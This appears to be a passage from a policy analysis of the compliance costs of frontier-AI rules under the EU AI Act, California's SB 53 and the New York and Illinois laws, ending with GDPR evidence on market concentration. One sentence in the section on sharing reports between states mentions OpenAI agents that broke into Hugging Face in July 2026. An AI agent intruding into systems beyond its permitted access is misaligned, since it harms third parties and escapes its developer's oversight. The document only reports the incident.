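Total cost = fixed part + variable part × (employees ÷ 100)

The fixed part is about €167,000 to €236,000, and the variable part is €97,000 to €166,000. A company with ten employees would therefore pay roughly €177,000 to €252,000, or €18,000 to €25,000 per employee. The company with 100 employees would pay more in total but only €2,600 to €4,000 per employee. The equal split was only an assumption, so the exact ratio is unreliable. Still, Renda and colleagues thought the upfront cost could be a barrier to entry and would deter newcomers more than companies already in the market.

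Both numbers became well known through the Center for Data Innovation, part of ITIF, an American think tank that Tech Monitor describes as pro-industry. Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* put the cost for a typical small or mid-sized company deploying a high-risk system at "up to €400,000". CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) replied that Mueller had probably reached the €31 billion by multiplying a high forecast of all AI investment in the EU by 17%. The arithmetic supports this, since the forecasts for 2021 to 2025 in the CEPS study add up to €182 billion, and 17.2% of that is €31.3 billion.

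CEPS objected that the main requirements would cover only high-risk systems, which it assumed to be 10% of the total, and that many companies already met some of those requirements. With both corrections, the study's yearly figures for the EU add up to about €2.4 billion over the same five years, or €4.4 billion with certification. CEPS was less fair about the €400,000 figure. It wrote that its original numbers were "actually different" and that Mueller had probably added two of them together, but its study had printed the sum as the upper end of the first-year cost for a company with 100 employees.

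The two sides also disagreed about whether to count the cost of a quality management system. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff said that including it would be "misleading", because most companies that make AI systems already had one. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) therefore gives much lower figures than the CEPS study. It estimates that compliance costs no more than 4% to 5% of investment in high-risk AI, and verification another 2% to 5%. For a €170,000 system, the total is about €10,000 to €17,000. The Commission's assumption is plausible for a maker of medical devices but less so for a new software company, the kind of firm that matters most for competition.

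Axel Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament, calculated that the higher figure, €400,000, would cut profit by 40% at a company with €10 million in turnover and a 10% profit margin, which earns €1 million. This is correct for the first year if the company starts with nothing in place. In later years, the €71,400 for maintenance would take about 7% of profit.

Later publications repeat these figures without most of the conditions. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) reports that compliance may cost as much as €400,000 for "some AI systems and models" and add as much as 17% to development costs. Its source for the 17% is the CEPS article that tried to limit how that figure was used. In March 2026, the €31 billion figure appeared again in the title of an opinion piece about makers of machinery and medical devices, *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*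 (Bonefeld-Dahl, 2026).

James Richardson and Eric Tanenblatt, who advise on regulatory risk at the law firm Dentons, also used the number in a January 2026 Fortune article about American state laws. They wrote that "industry estimates" put the overhead at about 17%, but named no source. They also cited PerceptIn, a self-driving start-up that budgeted $10,000 for compliance, faced a bill of more than $344,000 for each deployment and later closed. That was an actual bill rather than a forecast, but PerceptIn's business was deploying autonomous vehicles, which is very different from publishing a safety framework.

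They also cite a calculation by researchers at the Harvard Kennedy School that a 200% increase in fixed compliance costs would turn a start-up's operating margin from 13% to minus 7%. If revenue and other costs stay the same, that 20-point fall means compliance rose from 10% of revenue to 30%. Some heavily regulated start-ups may already spend 10% of revenue on compliance, but for a developer with $500 million in revenue, that would be $50 million a year before the increase.

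None of this applies directly to Articles 53 and 55 or to the state laws on frontier models. The law also doesn't yet require any company to spend the €400,000, because the EU has postponed the high-risk rules.

### A rough price for the state laws

All these estimates except the one in the Fortune article predate SB 53 and its successors, so estimating the cost of complying with the state laws requires some assumptions. If a frontier developer below the revenue threshold spends 40 hours on its transparency report and 160 hours on a procedure for reporting incidents, the total at $148 an hour is $29,600. The Future Society estimated that a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, the threshold at which the state laws begin to apply, costs nearly €2 billion. Even if that cost has since fallen by 90%, $29,600 is less than 0.02% of it.

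If a large frontier developer employs ten people at $300,000 each to work full time on the framework, the risk summaries and the reports, and the Illinois audit costs $1 million, the developer spends $4 million a year on compliance. That is 0.8% of revenue for a company that has just passed $500 million, and 0.02% for one with revenue of $20 billion. The larger company would probably spend more, because it releases more models, but it is unlikely to spend 40 times as much. The state laws therefore cost the smallest companies in the upper tier the most relative to their revenue.

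The audit is the hardest cost to estimate. The Future Society's figure for external evaluation, at most €410,200, is a poor guide, partly because the Illinois auditor need not test the model itself. Universities and non-profit groups also did most such evaluations in 2023, and The Future Society warned that their costs did not represent market prices. Renda and colleagues expected certification to be expensive in the early years, when many companies would need it and few bodies could provide it. The same could happen in Illinois in 2028. Even so, an audit would have to cost $5 million to equal 1% of revenue at the smallest company that needs one.

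AI systems may also do some of the compliance work, though outside evaluations and a lawyer's signature are harder to automate. If AI halved the cost of internal evaluations and paperwork in The Future Society's estimate, compliance would fall from 1.34% to about 0.76% of the cost of building the smallest model, and from 0.07% to 0.05% for the largest. The smallest model's share would still be about 16 times the largest's, down from 19 times.

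### Costs that the estimates leave out

Renda and colleagues excluded outside legal advice because the need for it varies so much between companies. Lawyers and consultants charged between €250 and €1,600 an hour, so a hundred hours would cost €25,000 to €160,000. The higher figure would nearly double the cost of a €170,000 system but add only about 0.3% to the cost of a €61 million model. The Future Society included legal staff for its evaluations but no outside lawyers. It took the cost of setting up a quality management system from the earlier study but left out the yearly cost of maintaining one.

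Delay could cost far more than compliance itself. The Future Society's payroll figure of €41.4 million comes to about €3.4 million a month. If those employees had nothing to do during a month's delay, the loss would be more than four times the compliance bill at 10^24 FLOP. In practice they would probably start on the next model, and a company can run many of the tests while it is still developing the current one. The loss would then be mainly in sales, which could still be serious for a start-up with one product. According to *Making digital regulation work*, an article on the policy site OECD.AI, a company may need six to 12 months to put a single technical standard into practice, and the European standards bodies were planning about 35 for the AI Act. Those standards mainly concern high-risk systems, so the delay for a model provider should be shorter.

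These estimates also leave out liability. The expected fine of €750,000 in the earlier example is almost as much as The Future Society's total for the smallest model. A company can reduce that risk by spending more on compliance, so adding the full expected fine to a generous compliance budget would count some of the cost twice. Published documents may also give people who sue a developer evidence that it knew of a danger. The cost of such lawsuits depends on whether harm occurs and what the documents reveal, and it could be very large for a company of any size.

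The cost of lost secrecy is even harder to estimate. Companies told Renda and colleagues that they would need specialised legal advice to protect their trade secrets when providing the required information. If an unusual training method gave a start-up a lead worth €1 million a month, a disclosure that helped rivals catch up one month sooner would cost it more than the evaluations and paperwork combined.

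In *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021), ITIF excludes three economy-wide effects it considers unquantifiable: deterred investment, slower adoption of digital technology and the departure of entrepreneurs. Haataja and Bryson's *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?* examines costs to individual organisations rather than economy-wide totals. Costs per organisation are more useful for judging whether a small company can compete.

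The estimates also leave out benefits. The Future Society argues that compliance can improve a developer's reputation and help it sell to other businesses, but did not count this in its calculation. If half of each extra euro of sales is profit, as in the earlier example, the developer of the €61 million model would recover its €824,000 compliance cost with about €1.65 million in additional sales. A little-known company may gain more than a famous one from reassuring customers this way, provided they believe its documents.

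## Which firms the thresholds catch, and the alternatives proposed

A compliance cost can protect the leading developers only if it falls on companies that might challenge them. By public estimates, the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP covers a few such companies. The American thresholds of 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue cover almost none.

### Which developers exceed each threshold

Governments have published little about which companies they regulate. *Article 52* of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to publish and update a list of systemic-risk models, subject to the protection of trade secrets, but no such list appears to be public yet. The Commission says its AI Office has been receiving information from providers since 2025, so the office presumably knows most of the names. New York opened a portal on November 10, 2026, where large frontier developers must register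 by January 1, 2027. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) notes that neither the law nor the state's announcement names a company.

The best public evidence comes from Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that estimates how much computing AI models take to train. By mid-2025 it had identified 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, from 12 developers. Nine are large companies or leading laboratories: Anthropic, ByteDance, Google, Huawei, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Saudi Aramco and xAI. The other three are Mistral, from France; Zhipu, a Chinese company now called Z.ai; and Inflection, an American start-up. DeepSeek is not on the list. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek's V2 model took 10^24 FLOP to train, a tenth of the threshold.

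These estimates are rough. Many developers do not say how much computing they used, so Epoch often infers it from a model's test scores. When it tested this method on models with known totals, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch thought another 22 models were below the threshold but could not rule them out. It based its figure for Mistral Large, 1.1 × 10^25, on the cost of training, and a small error would put that model below the threshold. Mistral Large 2, at 2.1 × 10^25, is more likely to be above it. A place on the list also does not prove that a model is on the EU market.

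Far fewer models are known to exceed 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI lists only xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26, an estimate Epoch calls speculative. In September 2026 the largest training run known to Epoch was still Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26. The true number of models above 10^26 is probably much higher. Epoch separately projected about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. It also found that the compute used to train leading language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a developer goes from 4 × 10^25 to 10^26 in seven months. Google, Meta and OpenAI had all reached roughly 4 × 10^25 by mid-2025, so they have very likely passed 10^26 since.

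The $500 million revenue threshold divides developers more sharply. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI's revenue at more than $40 billion a year and Anthropic's at about $65 billion. Every other company that mainly develops models was below $1 billion when last measured, in late 2025 or 2026. Google, Meta and Nvidia exceed the threshold many times over from their other businesses. xAI is now a large frontier developer whatever it earns from AI, because SpaceX has bought it and the state laws count affiliates' revenue.

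You and Bye's figures are run rates, which Epoch AI defines as recent revenue extrapolated over a year. The state laws use actual revenue in the previous calendar year, which is lower for a growing company. If a start-up's run rate grows at a constant percentage rate from $100 million in January to $800 million in December, it earns only about $337 million that year. It would therefore stay in the lower tier for all of the next year, even though its run rate was already well above $500 million.

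| Developer | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Revenue above $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Meta, OpenAI | Yes | Very likely | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | Very likely | Yes |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | Yes, through SpaceX |
| Aramco, ByteDance, Huawei, Nvidia | Yes | No public estimate | Yes |
| Mistral | Yes | No public estimate | Probably not in 2025 |
| Z.ai | Yes | No public estimate | Unclear; run rate below $1 billion |
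| Inflection | At the threshold | No public estimate | Unclear; run rate below $1 billion |

Mistral is the clearest example of a challenger that the EU regulates heavily and the American states may not regulate at all. An undated comparison by AIMultiple puts its revenue at $400 million. In September 2026 it raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, according to its announcement, *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*. The €3 billion is more than the nearly €2 billion that The Future Society estimates it would cost to build a model at 10^26 FLOP. If Mistral trained such a model, it would become a frontier developer in all three states. If its revenue then grew by a little over a quarter from $400 million, it would move into the upper tier the following January.

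### A start-up that crosses every threshold

Suppose a Californian start-up sells in the EU, California, New York and Illinois. It begins by adapting another company's model in 2027 and reaches a new threshold each year.

| Step | What changes in the EU | What changes in the three states |
|---|---|---|
| 2027: fine-tunes another company's model | Usually nothing | Nothing |
| 2028: trains its own model with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP | Articles 53 and 55 apply, and it must notify the Commission | Nothing |
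| 2029: trains a model with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP | The same duties apply to the new model | Basic transparency report and incident reports; employee protections in California |
| 2030: earns more than $500 million | The maximum fine rises with turnover once that exceeds €500 million | From January 2031: safety framework and risk summaries; disclosure statements and fees in New York and Illinois; a yearly audit in Illinois |

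Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that modifies a model normally becomes its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing that went into the original. Suppose the start-up picks a model that took 3 × 10^24 FLOP and uses 2 × 10^23 FLOP to fine-tune it. That is about 7% of the original, so the start-up has no duties as a provider. If it used more than 10^24 FLOP, it would become a provider, but it would have to document only its changes and the data it added.

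If the start-up does not know how much computing the original took and cannot estimate it, the limit is instead a third of 10^23 FLOP, the level above which the Commission generally treats a model that produces language, images or video as general-purpose. The start-up's 2 × 10^23 would be six times that limit, so the same work would make it a provider. For a systemic-risk model whose computing total is unknown, the limit is a third of 10^25, and a modifier that crosses it takes on the heavier duties as well. A large developer that keeps its computing total secret can therefore add to the burden on the small companies that adapt its models. The fallback should matter less for open-weight models, because outsiders can often estimate the total from a model's size and training data.

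The start-up's own computing is far below the 10^26 FLOP threshold in the three states. Whether it has duties could be less clear if it had fine-tuned a model that was above the threshold. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the US Federal Trade Commission, argues in *More on SB 53* (2025) that such a company has no duties because only its own computing counts. A reader commented on the article that the law also counts "the original training run". Chilson's reading fits the law's text better, but a cautious start-up might still pay a lawyer to confirm it.

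The start-up's position changes most in 2028, when it trains its own model. The Commission expects it to estimate how much computing the run will use before training begins, since a run of that size must be planned in advance. It then has two weeks to notify the Commission that it will pass 10^25 FLOP. Later training also counts, so if the start-up had built the model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and added 2 × 10^24 after release, it would have crossed the threshold with a product already on sale.

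Releasing the model under an open-source licence would not help much at this point. The open-source exemption from the documentation duties ends when a model becomes a systemic-risk model, as does the one that spares companies outside the EU the cost of appointing a representative there. Some start-ups would never have qualified for either. The Commission treats a model as commercial, and so ineligible, if its developer lets academics use it free but charges businesses, or requires users to buy support. Licences that ban commercial use, or require a separate agreement above a certain number of users, also disqualify a model.

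The start-up can argue that its model does not belong in the systemic-risk class because it is not among the most advanced. This argument should get easier for small developers as the most advanced models improve. A model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP used about a fortieth of the computing that Grok 4 did, and the Commission says it will consider how far a model exceeds the threshold. But the start-up must supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It cannot rely on its safeguards, because the Commission assesses what the model could do without them.

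The state laws first affect the start-up in 2029, when it begins to train the larger model. On the rough figures given earlier, the basic report and a procedure for reporting incidents would cost about $30,000. The company becomes a large frontier developer on January 1, 2031, because its 2030 revenue is above $500 million. The Illinois audit requirement starts 90 days later, and all the requirements together might cost $4 million a year. The EU's heavier duties start when the company may still have very little revenue. If its revenue were €20 million in 2028, the €981,300 that The Future Society estimates for a model at 10^25 FLOP would be about 5% of it.

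### Neil Chilson's objections to SB 53

Chilson thinks SB 53's costs exceed its benefits for companies of every size, but four of his objections concern the thresholds. One is that a company takes on many duties at once when its revenue passes $500 million. He compares this with a French rule that imposes extra duties on companies with 50 employees. A company near such a threshold may choose to stay small, which leaves the leading companies with fewer serious challengers.

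The size of the cliff depends on how much the duties cost. If they cost $4 million a year and half of each extra dollar of sales is profit, a company needs about $8 million in additional sales to offset them. It would have a reason to limit its sales only if it expected them to be between $500 million and $508 million. OpenAI's run rate roughly tripled in the year to August 2026, according to You and Bye. A company growing that fast would pass through this range in about five days. It might still delay a few contracts from December to January to postpone the duties for a year. The incentive to stay below the threshold would be stronger if an audit cost much more than expected, or if the company feared what the auditor would find.

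Chilson also warns that a large company could pay a small, exempt one to do the regulated work. SB 53 partly prevents this by counting affiliates' revenue, but an independent contractor is not an affiliate. EU law closes this gap by treating a company as the provider if it has a model developed and sells it under its own name.

Another objection is that the $500 million threshold counts revenue unrelated to AI. Chilson cites a count of about 9,100 American companies with sales above that in 2024, including banks, retailers and hospital systems. If one of them trained a frontier model, it would have the full set of duties from the start, whereas a specialist AI company with lower sales would not. This gives companies outside the AI industry a reason to buy from an existing developer instead of building their own model.

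Chilson concedes that they would nearly all do so anyway, because building a frontier model is so expensive and difficult. Compliance at $4 million would add only about 0.2% to a cost of $2 billion. Counting only AI revenue would be fairer to a bank, but hard to apply to a company like Google, which uses AI throughout its search and advertising businesses. Google could also influence the result by choosing how to do the accounting.

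The third objection is that exempting small companies is inconsistent with the law's safety purpose, since a model trained with 10^26 FLOP is no less dangerous because a small company made it. Chilson, who raises this objection, accepts the practical case for the exemption, that the full duties might otherwise become a "moat for incumbents". Legislators who want to protect both safety and competition have to accept some inconsistency. Small frontier developers must still report incidents, which limits the problem, but they do not have to explain how they assess catastrophic risk.

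Developers below the computing threshold do not have to file even incident reports, and some of their models may be quite capable. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by only about four months since January. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months in October, when the leading open-weight model was Z.ai's GLM-5.3. No public estimate puts GLM-5.3 above 10^26 FLOP. If it is below that threshold, the state laws do not apply to it, although it can do roughly what the most capable closed models could do half a year earlier.

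Chilson's last objection is that small companies cannot rely on the exemption, and should plan for it to "narrow or vanish". The legislature's remark that smaller companies' models might need more legislation supports this, as does the yearly review of definitions that starts in January 2027. Chilson wrote before the bill passed, so the prediction can now be compared with what legislators did next.

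New York and Illinois both copied the $500 million revenue threshold. Their shorter deadline for incident reports adds slightly to the duties of small developers, but so far no state has moved small developers into the upper tier.

The exemption could still shrink without any new law. As computing gets cheaper, more small companies will cross 10^26 FLOP and have to meet at least the basic duties. The $500 million revenue threshold is fixed in dollars, so more companies will exceed it as the AI market grows. Whether this harms competition depends on which threshold a company crosses. A company with $500 million in revenue can pay for a safety framework, but one that has just trained its first large model may have no sales.

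Chilson's article also identifies a cost that the exemption does not remove, because most of SB 53's whistleblower protections apply to frontier developers of every size. Chilson feared that an employee facing dismissal could file a weak claim and have a court freeze the decision for months. He opposes the bill, so he has an interest in making this argument as strong as possible, and courts can reject weak claims. But a dispute with one employee would probably cost a small developer more than writing its transparency report.

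### Changing what triggers the duties

Several proposals would change which companies the rules apply to or how much compliance costs. The table compares who would pay under each proposal and which risks it would leave uncovered.

| Proposal | Who would pay | Risks the rules would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Higher computing threshold | Developers of the very largest models | Capable models that take less computing to train |
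| Threshold based on research spending | The biggest spenders, including start-ups with little revenue | Dangerous models from companies that spend less |
| Duties phased in by size | Smaller companies pay sooner, or mid-sized ones pay less, depending on where the phases start | Some risks at companies that do not yet have every duty |
| One filing for several governments | The same developers, but less | Anything the agreed filing leaves out |
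| Standard templates | The same developers, but less | Unusual risks that do not fit the form |
| Private governance bodies | Developers that join, and victims who lose the right to sue | Developers that stay out or choose a lenient body |

The simplest change would be for the EU to raise its computing threshold. The Commission can do this without a new act of Parliament, and can also add other measures of a model's abilities. Based on public estimates for their older models, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would exempt Mistral and Z.ai. Epoch AI concluded that any computing threshold would have to rise over time or cover a large number of models. But developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing, so some of the exempted models would be as capable as those the EU first meant to regulate. The Commission could still designate those models one at a time.

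In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose making the developer's size the main test for coverage, rather than the model's. They suggest covering any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published the paper shortly after Ball joined the White House's science office.

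Their main complaint about computing thresholds is that computing is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. OpenAI's o1 model, first released in September 2024, works through a problem before answering and does better when it has more time. Its small version, o1-mini, outperformed many larger models at mathematics and coding but was almost certainly below the threshold in SB 1047. A company could also run hundreds of small models as a team. Each might fall below the threshold even if the team was more dangerous than one large model.

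It is also hard to decide which computing counts when, for example, a developer uses one model to generate training data for another, or restarts a run that failed halfway. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that states could answer these questions differently, so one state might cover a model that its neighbour did not. Large developers can afford engineers and lawyers to keep a model just below the threshold, while a small developer may struggle to work out whether its model is above or below it.

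Some dangers have little to do with any single model. A developer might fail to protect a valuable algorithm from theft, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. Two models might be dangerous together, for instance if one was a skilled autonomous agent and the other could provide detailed information about biological weapons. A rule that applies to the whole company can cover its security, hiring and internal use of AI. SB 53 already does some of this for large developers through the safety framework.

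Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a high spending threshold would spare start-ups and reduce pressure towards market concentration. It would spare most start-ups, but a spending test like the one in Anthropic's 2026 proposal would also catch well-funded challengers with no sales. A laboratory that raised $3 billion and spent $1.5 billion a year before selling anything would have full duties under a spending test but only basic ones under SB 53. Mistral could be in this position if it spends its new money quickly. The burden should be bearable, since $4 million in compliance costs is 0.4% of $1 billion in spending. For a company just over SB 53's threshold, the same costs would be 0.8% of revenue.

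This stricter treatment is an advantage for safety. Research spending is a better indicator of what a company can build than sales are, so a spending test would close the gap that Chilson identified for well-funded companies.

A company could try to avoid a spending test by splitting its research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators can already treat related companies as one, and that so few companies work at the frontier that evasion would be obvious. Deciding which expenses count as research could cause more trouble. Many engineers work on both new models and existing products, and a company near the $1 billion threshold would have a reason to count their salaries as product expenses.

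The more serious objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to companies well behind the frontier. If a $50 million model could help someone make a biological weapon, a rule for companies that spend $1 billion would miss it. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge this problem and say they have no very good answer. They suggest investing heavily in defences for critical infrastructure, and still think the biggest developers would need rules of their own. A spending test therefore works best if the worst risks come from the most expensive research. The small gap between open-weight and closed models makes that less certain.

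### Making the duties cheaper

Legislators could add duties gradually as a company's revenue rises. Suppose a large developer's duties come in four equal parts that cost $1 million each. If the parts began at $125 million, $250 million, $375 million and $500 million in revenue, a company would pay 0.8% of its revenue at each step. That is the same as the present peak, and companies that now pay almost nothing would face new costs. If the parts began at $500 million, $1 billion, $1.5 billion and $2 billion, the peak would fall to 0.2% and no new company would have to pay. But a company with revenue of $900 million would have only a quarter of the duties instead of all of them.

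The order of the duties would then matter a great deal. The public learns most about a developer from its safety framework and risk summaries, so legislators might require those first and the audit last. The EU already makes some allowance for size elsewhere in the AI Act. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the amended Act extends its support measures to "small mid-caps", companies that have outgrown the official definition of a small business. This makes the EU's own size cutoff less abrupt, but it doesn't change the duties on model providers.

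Sharing documents between governments would save developers from repeating the same work. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes that states exchange confidential safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. The main aim is to inform more states about risks inside the companies. Narayan gives the example of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Most of the agents were running on an unreleased OpenAI research model.

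Sharing reports would cut the cost of filing them only if each state accepted reports written for another. In the earlier example of shared work across states, a single filing would reduce the cost of complying in three states from €900,000 to €700,000. Most of this saving would go to large developers, because small ones have little to file. A single filing would help small developers more if many other states passed similar laws. States would need to agree on the strictest version of each duty, or developers would have a reason to file under the weakest.

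Standard templates reduce the work of deciding what to write. The law firm Paul, Weiss reported that the AI Office published one for the training summary on July 24, 2025. Templates help newcomers more than incumbents, which have many lawyers and can design their own documents. If a standard procedure for incident reports halved the 160 hours assumed earlier, a small frontier developer would save about $11,800, or 40% of its total cost. Templates would work less well for safety frameworks. A detailed form would probably follow the leading developers' methods, and a company could fill in every box without mentioning a danger that nobody had foreseen.

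### Private governance bodies

Dean Ball has also proposed a larger change, in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A government would authorise private organisations to set safety standards for AI developers and check compliance. Joining would be voluntary, and developers that joined and met the standards would be protected from lawsuits over harm their customers caused by misusing their models. The government would review the private organisations and could withdraw its authorisation from a careless one.

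Competition between these private bodies could help small developers. One might specialise in open-weight models or start-ups and write standards that suit them, while a single regulator tends to write one set of rules for everyone. Private bodies could also update their standards faster than a legislature can amend a law. But they would depend on developers for income, and the largest developers would be their most valuable customers. A body might not survive if its strictness drove one of those customers away, so the government would need enough expertise to notice when standards fell.

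The protection from lawsuits would be worth most to the developers with the most users. If certification cost $2 million a year, a company that expected to pay $100 million a year in claims over misuse would gain $98 million by getting certified. A start-up that expected $1 million in claims would lose $1 million, but if it stayed out, customers and insurers might prefer its certified competitors. People harmed by misuse would bear part of the cost, since they could no longer recover money from a certified developer. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite their own separate work as examples of differing views on whether regulation should replace this kind of liability or use it. Fees in proportion to revenue would reduce the advantage for large developers, and the government could make such fees a condition of authorising a certifying body.

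## What earlier disclosure laws did to smaller competitors

Economists have not had time to measure how AI reporting rules affect competition, but they have studied several older laws that made companies document or publish what they do. They have written most about the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law that became enforceable on May 25, 2018.

The GDPR could have favoured large companies in three ways. It created paperwork, and some of the cost is the same for every firm, however small. It limited what companies could do with personal data, which many of them used to earn money from advertising. It also gave customers a reason to prefer well-known suppliers that they trusted to comply. AI reporting rules create paperwork and may affect customers' trust, but they mostly leave a developer free to use data and sell its model as before. Harm from the GDPR's limits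 on data is therefore poor evidence about the effects of AI reporting rules.

### Which suppliers websites kept

Websites typically rely on other companies, called vendors, to sell advertising, count visitors and host videos. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, recorded the vendors that more than 27,000 popular websites used. They scanned the sites just before the GDPR deadline and 13 more times by early December 2018, through a connection that made them appear to be visiting from France.

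Within a week of the deadline, the average site had cut its number of vendors by 15%, from 14.5 to 12.4. Johnson and colleagues measured market concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of all firms' percentage market shares. Ten equal firms score 1,000 and a monopoly scores 10,000. Across all vendors, the index rose by 17%, from 146 to 171, because sites were more likely to drop the smaller ones. The table shows the four largest types of service. The last column covers sites that had used both the leading vendor and a competitor, and then dropped one of them in the first week.

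| Service | Index before | Index one week later | Change by end of 2018 | Share of these sites that kept the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | 348 | 436 | +6.3% | 98.9% (Google) |
| Hosting | 1,892 | 1,936 | −1.5% | 74.3% (Google) |
| Audience measurement | 4,116 | 4,355 | −0.2% | 93.5% (Google) |
| Social media | 4,251 | 4,412 | −3.6% | 87.2% (Facebook) |

Google and Facebook account for the whole increase in market concentration. Among the other vendors, the concentration index fell by 6%, so size alone did not help much. *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, which followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months, also found that Google gained market share while most other vendors lost it.

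The websites themselves were choosing Google. A preference among visitors for sharing data with names they recognised does not seem to explain the result, because concentration rose by similar amounts at sites with and without a tool for notices or consent. The websites had some reason to care whether their vendors obeyed the law, since the French regulator later fined a newspaper's site €50,000 over its use of cookies. But a site that wants to share less data may simply drop the less useful of two vendors. Johnson and colleagues mention both explanations, and their data cannot separate them. The difference matters for AI because a reporting rule gives customers no reason to use fewer suppliers.

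By the end of 2018, the overall index had returned to its level before the deadline. Of the four largest types of service, only advertising was still more concentrated, though some much smaller types were too. One possible reason for the reversal is that regulators issued no fines in this industry until late 2020, so websites may have stopped worrying about being fined. Stricter enforcement might have made the change last. The later figures are less reliable because Johnson and colleagues had only one scan from before the deadline and no unaffected websites for comparison. The first week's result is much more convincing, since three-quarters of the fall in vendors happened within a few days.

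### Fewer apps and fewer investments

Apps can be very cheap to build, so a modest compliance cost could keep many out of the market. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the GDPR took effect, and the number of new ones fell by 47%.

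The apps that disappeared had only about 3% of total usage. Their developers had already paid to build them, so an app was worth keeping if it earned more than the cost of complying. More than a million apps didn't, which suggests that most were earning almost nothing. Consumers and competitors probably lost little when these apps disappeared.

The fall in new apps was more harmful. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%, nearly as much as the total number of new apps. Developers apparently could not predict which apps would succeed, so the law deterred future successes along with future failures. The entry condition given earlier depends on expected profit. If companies often misjudge that profit, some of those that a rule deters would have become serious competitors. Janßen and colleagues estimate that consumers eventually lose about a third of the benefit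 they get from apps, assuming that the missing apps are a random selection. The estimate leaves out the value of better privacy.

It is harder to show that the GDPR caused all this. In the following year, 42% of apps by EU developers disappeared, but so did 38% to 50% of those from Israel, India, Japan, Korea, Russia and Taiwan. Janßen and colleagues think the law affected developers everywhere, since it covers any company that handles EU residents' data. But a worldwide change unrelated to the GDPR would produce the same pattern. Google was also removing apps that broke its own rules, including more than 700,000 in 2017.

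Two other findings support the GDPR as an explanation. The number of new apps also fell by about half on Apple's store, where Google's rules do not apply. On Google's store, 30% of the apps that asked for sensitive information disappeared within one quarter, compared with 16% of other apps. The GDPR therefore probably caused much of the decline, but its exact share is uncertain.

Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German app developers, whose answers help to separate the effects of paperwork from those of limits on data. Administrative burdens were a problem for 85% and additional costs for 48%. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in 11 had decided not to release an app they had already developed. But 38% of those who relied on advertising also said their revenue had fallen. The survey missed developers who had already left the market,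 so it may understate the harm.

Compliance costs and lower expected earnings can together stop an app from being built when neither would do so alone. Suppose an app costs €10,000 to build and its developer expects it to earn €13,000. If complying with the law costs €2,000, the developer still expects a €1,000 profit. But if the law also cuts expected earnings by 10%, to €11,700, they no longer cover the total cost of €12,000. In this example, an AI reporting rule would add only the €2,000 compliance cost, so its effect would probably be smaller than the app study suggests, even on cheap products.

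Investment in start-ups also fell. Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture capital deals in the EU and the United States from January 2014 to April 2019. INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021) reports that the number of monthly deals in the EU fell by 26% relative to the United States after the GDPR took effect, and by 30% for companies up to three years old. The relative fall was largest in the first six months and partly continued for the next six.

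A fall in Europe's deals relative to America's can overstate the damage if investors moved money from Europe to America. For example, if each region had 100 deals a month and ten moved from Europe to America, Europe would have lost 10% of its deals but would have 18% fewer than America. The comparison with the rest of the world, excluding the United States, gave similar results, so such moves probably don't explain the whole relative fall.

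Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, used a stricter comparison. They measured how funding changed in European industries that depend heavily on data relative to other European industries, then compared that difference with the same difference in the United States. This removes any change that affected all European start-ups equally. Funding rounds with American but no European investors fell by 19% in the data-dependent industries. American investors may have found it harder to judge a start-up's legal risk without a local partner.

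If so, legal uncertainty can hurt a start-up even when its compliance costs are small. INFORMS also lists uncertainty among the likely causes, because nobody knew what regulators in different EU countries would accept. The AI Act's duty to use "state-of-the-art" evaluations could worry investors similarly, although the Code of Practice and a single regulator should make that duty more predictable. The American state laws list what small frontier developers must publish, so they create much less uncertainty.

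### Costs and profits by size of firm

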